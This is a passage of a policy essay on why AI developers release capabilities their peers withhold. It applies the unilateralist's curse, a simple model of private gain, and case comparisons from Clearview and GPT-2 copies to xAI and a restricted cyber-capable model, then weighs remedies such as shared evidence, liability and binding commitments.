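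The ideal head start calculated for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. This figure is much less reliable than the general result. It applies to a contest over two flaws, and with one flaw the typical answer was 12 weeks. It also depends on a penalty for delay that had to be assumed. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances of success from published test results while playing five different security experts.

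There is some evidence that a head start can help. Landolt and colleagues cite a report by Mozilla that it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. That was about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

The game has only one laboratory, and the authors leave competition between laboratories to later work. The attacker stays a generation behind for as long as that laboratory chooses. In reality, another developer can end the defenders' head start at any time. Commey, whose paper cites this one, allows for that possibility by letting adversaries find substitutes on their own. Together, the two papers imply that a first mover does the most damage while defenders are still using their head start to repair their software. The same release could do much less harm a few months later, after they have finished.

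This applies only where defenders have something to fix. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and an update can protect a browser, but no similar preparation protects a woman from a fake nude image. For harms like that, withholding helps mainly by keeping the tool from people who can't get it any other way.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Several first movers have defended their releases by saying that the capability was coming anyway. Gokaslan and Cohen said this about GPT-2, Betker about voice cloning and Mostaque about image generators. They were sometimes right. Salesforce, for example, released a similar model soon after OpenGPT-2.

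The defence works only if another developer was both able to build the same thing and willing to release it soon. Google could have offered face search in 2011 but had not done so fifteen years later. The other product must also be about as easy to use and reach about as many people. The undressing websites that came before Grok, for example, operated on a much smaller scale.

Even if another company would soon have released the same tool, the first company to release it is responsible for some of the harm. If the tool causes 100 cases of abuse a month and the other company would have launched it four months later, the first company is responsible for 400 cases that would not otherwise have happened. It can fairly deny responsibility for many of the later cases, unless its early start made them worse. Likewise, a company that says its model was inevitable cannot take credit for everything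 useful that has been done with it since, because people would have had most of those benefits a few months later.

It is easy to underestimate the importance of a small chance that nobody else would have acted. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a competitor will release a similar tool in six months, but thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will do so for ten years. On average, its release brings the tool forward by almost a year and a half, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case. Believing that a competitor would probably have released the tool soon is therefore a much weaker excuse than knowing that one was about to.

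Expecting another developer to release can also bring about a release. If five developers would each prefer to wait but expect one of the others to release, any of them may go first to avoid coming second. Afterwards, each can say that the release was inevitable, although none of them would have released if it had trusted the others to wait. The launch of ChatGPT partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI feared rivals that were in fact holding back.

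Good evidence for the claim would be a competing project that was already close to release and did not depend on the first mover. GPT-5.5 is such an example for hacking ability. Later products, such as Kakao Brain's image generator, are weaker evidence because the first mover may have inspired them or shown that they would sell.

A developer could also record its forecast before the release so that others can check it afterwards. Commey recommends that anyone reviewing a release name the groups it would affect, list the substitutes available to each, and estimate how much the release would add by a stated date. These details would make a general claim of inevitability testable. For instance, Mostaque's remark about a Russian copy of Stable Diffusion would support his argument only if the copy's developers had also planned to publish it.

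## Do the episodes show misjudgment, different values or private gain?

Correctly predicting that a rival is about to release something does not explain why a developer wanted to go first. The five tests narrow down the reasons. The table applies them to eleven people and companies, including Leahy, who held back in the end. Brackets show the confidence in each entry: high where documents or conduct are conclusive, medium where the evidence favors one answer, and low where the entry is close to a guess.

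| First mover | Shared its peers' aim? | Did an estimation error decide it? | Private gain? | Reconsidered on hearing peers' reasons? | Time brought forward, and net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | No (medium) | No (medium) | Yes (high) | No, but heard few (medium) | Years, for American police; net harm unclear (low) |
| Leahy | Yes (medium) | No (medium) | Attention (high) | Yes (high) | None, he did not publish (high) |
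| Gokaslan and Cohen | Yes (medium) | No, OpenAI erred more (medium) | Reputation (high) | No, but nobody discussed them with the pair (high) | Weeks; little harm (medium) |
| Stability AI | Partly (medium) | Probably not (low) | Yes (high) | No (medium) | Months to a year; net harm unclear (low) |
| OpenAI, with ChatGPT | Mostly (low) | Partly (medium) | Yes (high) | Had not heard them (medium) | Two to four months; net harm unclear (low) |
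| ElevenLabs | Partly (medium) | At launch perhaps, later no (medium) | Yes (high) | No (medium) | Months to a year; net harm unclear (low) |
| Kilcher | No (medium) | No (low) | Attention (high) | No (high) | Hardly any; little harm (medium) |
| Hartford | No (high) | No (medium) | Attention (medium) | No (high) | Hardly any; little harm (low) |
| Mistral AI | Mostly (medium) | No (low) | Yes (medium) | Partly, afterwards (medium) | Hardly any; little harm (low) |
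| xAI, with photo editing | In words only (medium) | In the first days perhaps (low) | Yes (medium) | No (high) | Time unknown (low); net harm (high) |
| Z.AI | Partly (medium) | Too early to tell (low) | Yes (high) | Partly (medium) | Too early to tell (low) |

All seven companies gained, but that is limited evidence that they acted for gain, because companies rarely launch products they expect to lose money on, and Google or Microsoft could have earned money from most of the same products. The first movers often differed from their peers more in what they could lose than in what they could gain. Clearview had much less money to lose than Meta, which paid $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a Texas lawsuit over its face tagging, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*, on top of its earlier settlement in Illinois.

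### Adding private gain to the model

In the basic model, an actor takes a step if its true value V* plus the actor's error d is above zero. Suppose that an actor also counts something its peers do not, such as its own profit or the special importance it attaches to openness. If that extra is worth b, the actor goes ahead when

V* + d + b > 0

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five actors can each take a step whose true value is −2, and their errors in estimating that value are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If no actor has a private gain (b = 0), each goes ahead about 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 11%. If one actor has a private gain of 3, the step is worth +1 to that actor, who then goes ahead 84% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead rises to 86%.

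Better shared information would make everyone's errors smaller. The second column of figures shows what happens if the errors are half as large.

| Private gain of one actor | Chance that someone acts, error spread 1 | Chance that someone acts, error spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 23% | 2% |
| 3 | 86% | 98% |

Whether information helps depends on whether the actor's private gain exceeds the harm. For a step worth −2, information almost eliminates the problem when the actor has no private gain. It also helps when the gain is 1, because the actor still has to misjudge the step to go ahead. When the gain is 3, information makes the problem worse, because the actor held back only when it misjudged the step.

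The arithmetic is the same if b stands for a difference in values. But the actor would describe b differently, because someone who values openness thinks the peers have left something out of their calculations.

Expecting someone else to act makes an actor's private gain count for more. Suppose an actor believes that 90% of the consequences will happen whatever it does. If this shrinks the harm, the benefit and the errors in judging them by the same proportion, a negative estimate stays negative, and an actor with no private gain still holds back. But the gain from being first does not shrink, so a private gain of 0.3 now has the same effect as a gain of 3 did before, and the chance that someone acts is again 86%. The belief that someone else would have done it is therefore most dangerous when a company already has a modest reason to go ahead.

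### Where misjudgment fits best

The unilateralist's curse explains the GPT-2 copies better than it explains any other episode in the table, because many well-meaning groups could have published a copy. Error also contributed to the launches of ChatGPT and ElevenLabs.

Someone defending the curse as a general explanation could add that the prospect of profit encourages error, and that when several founders are equally tempted, the most optimistic will still launch first.

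A company that released a product because it misjudged the harm has a reason to stop once the harm is plain, but ElevenLabs and xAI largely carried on. The students who published OpenGPT-2 seem to have judged its danger about right, so the episode whose structure best matches the unilateralist's curse lacks the bad outcome that defines the curse.

### Openness as a principle and as a tactic

Some people see publishing weights as a question of who owns the technology. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and suggests that they might decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". It also grants that open weights let criminals escape any gatekeeper. Someone who puts ownership first could accept every forecast of misuse that Google's researchers made in 2022 and still publish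 the model. This is the strongest argument that the episodes show different values, and Hartford is an almost perfect example.

This explanation fits companies less well, because their openness has tended to change with their interests. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quotes an email that Sutskever wrote in January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's founding. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, but should share everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk has sued OpenAI for betraying its founding agreement. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that, under questioning in that case, he agreed xAI had not published its advanced versions of Grok but said it would.

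A developer's values are easier to believe in when acting on them goes against its interests. Stability AI published its weights when it was unknown and needed attention, then tried to hold back the next version. Hartford has been more consistent, though he had little money at stake either way.

### Altman's email to the board

The clearest commercial argument for an open release comes from OpenAI, which was mostly withholding its models. On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduced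 the passage.

Altman was writing to his own directors, so he had less need to make the plan look attractive than he would have in an announcement. OpenAI did not publish such a model in the months that followed, so the email is evidence of what its leaders found persuasive, not of why they launched anything. But if OpenAI had released one, it could have publicly defended the release as a gift to researchers, and outsiders would have had trouble telling it from Mostaque's.

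The email also connects two explanations that can seem like rivals, private gain and the expectation that somebody else would act. OpenAI stood to gain from going first only because it had that expectation.

### Fear of a rival

David Scalzo, the Clearview investor who foresaw a possible dystopian future, also told Hill that "you can't ban technology". *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible Courage!* (Read, 2020) called this one of Silicon Valley's founding principles, but the belief also suited Scalzo's financial interest in Clearview.

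Such forecasts have a mixed record. Most of the industry watchers described in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) thought the big companies would eventually have to offer face search, as they had been forced to offer chatbots, but three years later none of them had offered it.

The belief that rivals would catch up was correct for hacking. In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). But OpenAI also limited access to its model. The claim of inevitability assumes that rivals will both build an equivalent model and offer it to everybody, and the second does not necessarily follow from the first.

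A developer may also fear that its rival's version would be worse than its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which both players suffer if things go badly. The worse a player expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it is willing to move, if it believes its own system would be safer. The most worried player can therefore race the hardest, even if its own safety work is poor. The paper calls this a form of the unilateralist's curse, but its players compete for a prize that only one can win. Better estimates alone would not lead them to choose what a planner acting for both would choose, because they would also need a shared aim.

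### Who changed course after hearing the reasons?

If information corrects misjudgment but doesn't reduce a large private gain, how the first developer to release responds to its peers' reasons for withholding should help show whether misjudgment or private gain led to the release.

Leahy is the only person in the table who reversed a decision to release because of what his peers told him. He did so although many, perhaps most, of the people who wrote to him supported publication, and he still stood by most of his argument, according to the passages quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of deference "comply in action, defy in thought".

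OpenAI may be a second, weaker example. Altman had publicly mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos Preview to chosen users. TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reports that on April 30, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, he confirmed that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5 Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders". He may have come to accept Anthropic's reasons, or OpenAI may have reached the same view from its own tests. The same uncertainty applies to Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro.

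Clearview, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and xAI carried on, and those that tightened their rules did so after pressure from courts, customers, governments or the press. PimEyes likewise blocked searches for children's faces after Hill wrote about the danger, according to Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023).

When a first mover carries on after its peers explain why they held back, that is some evidence that it is acting for private gain, but it reveals less about motive than a change of course would. Suppose, for illustration, that half of well-meaning first movers would reconsider after hearing their peers' reasons, compared with one in ten of those acting for profit. If both motives were equally likely at the outset, a first mover that reconsidered would be 83% likely to be well-meaning, while one that carried on would be 64% likely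 to be acting for profit, up only modestly from 50%.

The peers also seldom tried persuasion. OpenAI telephoned Leahy before he had published, but nobody is known to have called Mostaque or the founders of ElevenLabs. One commenter on Leahy's case suspected that he would have published out of spite if the same arguments had reached him as insults on 4chan. Another disagreed, pointing out that Leahy had answered plenty of rude critics. Either way, a competitor's response to a press release or a lawyer's letter is poor evidence of whether it would listen to a direct appeal.

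There is better evidence about the companies' later conduct. By then, ElevenLabs and xAI had seen the abuse themselves, so neither needed to talk to anyone else to correct its estimate of the harm.

### Motives are hard to read

Founders' statements about their motives deserve little weight. Ton-That told the US Senate that Clearview would "welcome regulation and oversight", and suggested that face recognition could help expose deepfakes and fake profiles. But his company has been fighting the British regulator's fine since 2022. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in developing giant AI models, at about the time he was incorporating xAI. Asked about this in court, he called the letter "just an open, non-binding letter".

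Values also shape estimates, which makes misjudgment harder to tell apart from different values. Mostaque thought that central control of AI was the greater danger, and he also predicted that nearly all users would mean well. He may have believed that prediction partly because it made it easier to act on his worry about central control. In the extended model, d and b are separate numbers, but in a person they can be connected. More evidence may then not shrink the error, because the person interprets it favourably. The same is true of people who withhold. A safety team that has spent months imagining attacks will probably expect more of them than occur, which is roughly what Clark thought had happened at OpenAI.

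The companies that hold back have private interests too. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many academics saw no reason for withholding it except publicity. Seven years later, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement of Mythos Preview "a PR success, if nothing else". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* shows that both accepted the model was a significant advance. Restriction can also bring influence, because a company that selects its customers helps to decide which defenders get the best tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

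Meta's record with face recognition reflects less well on developers that withhold. The company considered adding it to smart glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical and ethical concerns, according to ARY News' *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year*. By May 2025 it was planning a launch at a time when, according to a memo, "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy elsewhere. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, which carries a New York Times report, quotes the memo. Its writer was worried about critics, and keeping them busy elsewhere would not change the harm to strangers.

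Self-interested restraint can make a good release look like a bad one. In the five-actor example, suppose the step is instead worth +1, and four of the actors are large companies that each expect to lose 3 from a scandal. Each of the four goes ahead 2.3% of the time, and the fifth, which has nothing to lose and no special gain, goes ahead 84% of the time. The chance that someone acts is 86%, the same as for the harmful step with one greedy actor. An observer would see four refusals and one release in both cases, and could tell them apart only with evidence about the harm itself or about why the four refused.

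### Is unilateral action mostly good?

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that the group's judgment deserves respect. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes this with examples of people who acted against the consensus around them and were right, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay also argues that society already discourages dissent in many ways, from loss of funding to prison, and that a general rule of deference would add another obstacle to progress.

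Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, admitting it is not at all clear that the world would be better off if everyone throughout history had followed their advice. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet.

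In reply, "The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. It adds that Ellsberg, in deciding whether to leak the Pentagon Papers, could have imagined a vote that included the citizens from whom the government was hiding them. Even if unilateral action has done more good than harm, the curse can still be real, because in a society that is far too obedient, a bias towards acting alone brings the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. The paper suggests that science was once like that but no longer is, since researchers now win prizes for being first.

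That last point applies strongly to AI. Semmelweis and Tubman made great personal sacrifices, whereas publishing its weights helped Stability AI attract investors. The obstacles the essay lists did not restrain these companies much. The essay suggests that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor where the dangers are well known, as with weapons. AI releases support this, because the first movers that did the clearest harm were not especially altruistic.

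A comment beneath the essay also questions the choice of examples. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were often involved in what the papers revealed, so they did not share an aim with Ellsberg. If the curse does not apply to cases like that, they cannot be evidence that the curse is good.

Armstrong offers a more practical defence of acting alone. Markets depend on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs fail, but society gains from the few who succeed, so it can be good for each to try even when each is probably wrong. This works if the entrepreneurs and their investors bear the losses, but it works badly when the harm falls on a stranger, as with a cloned voice or a fake nude.

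### Were the peers right to hold back?

The answer differs from case to case and depends on whose interests count. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the actors able to take a step, but note that this seems unfair if two of three such actors favour a step that nearly all of the millions of people it affects oppose. The vote would also leave out people who could have built the capability but didn't because they thought it a bad idea. Mostaque's consultation about Stable Diffusion had a similar bias.

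The peers were probably right to keep face search from the general public. Stalkers have already used such tools, and everyone with a photograph online bears the risk. Allyn notes that blind people would benefit, but a phone that recognises only its owner's friends could provide much of that benefit. Police use is harder to judge. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked an audience at Harvard whether they would have favoured using Clearview to identify the rioters who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, or to identify dead Russian soldiers in Ukraine so that their bodies could be returned to their families. He said that such uses complicate the story. Many people who dislike the company would probably approve of both.

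OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-2, and the public would probably have said so, judging by Leahy's correspondents, though they were mostly people interested in programming. OpenAI's restraint also could not have lasted. Training a model of that class from scratch cost about $50,000 in 2019, by Gokaslan and Cohen's estimate, and about $20 by 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

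With image generators and cloned voices, the peers were right about the main danger but held back more than it required. OpenAI and Google could offer image generation through their own services, as they soon did, without letting anyone train a copy of the model on a neighbour's face. A voice service that checks the speaker's consent keeps most of the benefit of voice cloning. The people whose faces and voices others have copied would very likely have supported such limits.

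ChatGPT is the least certain case. Tens of millions of people chose to use it within two months, which is some sign of public approval, but they were judging the chatbot rather than the race it set off among developers. The peers were plainly right to withhold tools that undress strangers in images, and it is hard to imagine the public disagreeing.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview also looks right for its first months. It gave defenders time to repair software, and under Landolt and colleagues' model, some head start is better than none in most cases. Swire and Martin expected less damage than Anthropic's announcement implied, but even if they were right, the loss from waiting a few months was modest.

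### A different remedy for each cause

If misjudgment is the cause, developers should share their evidence before anyone releases. When this works, it can be quick, as with OpenAI's hour-long call with Leahy. But Bostrom and colleagues note that the actors may not know who the others are, that talking takes time, and that the evidence may itself be dangerous. For example, a laboratory that explains exactly how its model breaks into software gives away part of what it was withholding.

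Voting would help even against private gain if everyone obeyed the result. In the constructed example where one of the five actors gains 3, a majority vote would approve the harmful step only about 0.3% of the time. But the actor who stands to gain is also the most likely to ignore the vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a nation that wants a say in a joint decision but plans to go ahead whatever the result, and they doubt that the others should let it take part.

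When the first mover acts for private gain, the remedy is liability and law. If a court could make it pay 2 for a harm of 2, its gain would fall from 3 to 1, and the chance that someone acts would drop from 86% to 23%. Clearview's history suggests such pressure works slowly and incompletely. A court filing in the class action said the company's investment and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation", according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. Yet Clearview reported its highest revenue ever for 2024, and Hal Lambert, one of its new chief executives, planned to triple revenue the next year, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*.

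Damages also have little effect on a company that cannot pay them. The ban on private customers in Clearview's 2022 settlement applied regardless of the company's finances, though Fortune (2024) reports that the deal still let it work with federal agencies and with police outside Illinois. A penalty cannot undo the release of model weights, so any rule has to bind the developer before release.

When people's values differ, neither evidence nor fines will make them agree. *Beyond the Binary* finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and proposes tiers in which greater openness requires stronger evidence of safety. These tiers could settle disputes about how much testing is enough, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks people have a right to own the model whatever the tests find. A legislature has a better claim than any company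 to decide that dispute. People can obey a law even if they voted against it, just as Leahy deferred to a norm he only half accepted.

If developers release something because they fear their rivals will, the remedy is a commitment that binds all of them and that each can check. We can also test whether a developer that gives this reason is sincere, because if it released something only because others were about to, it should support a rule that stops everyone, including itself.

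Most first movers had more than one motive, and the remedies can reinforce each other. In the constructed example, sharing information does not help against an actor that gains 3 from a step worth −2. But if liability cuts that gain to 1, halving the errors lowers the chance of a release from 23% to 2%.
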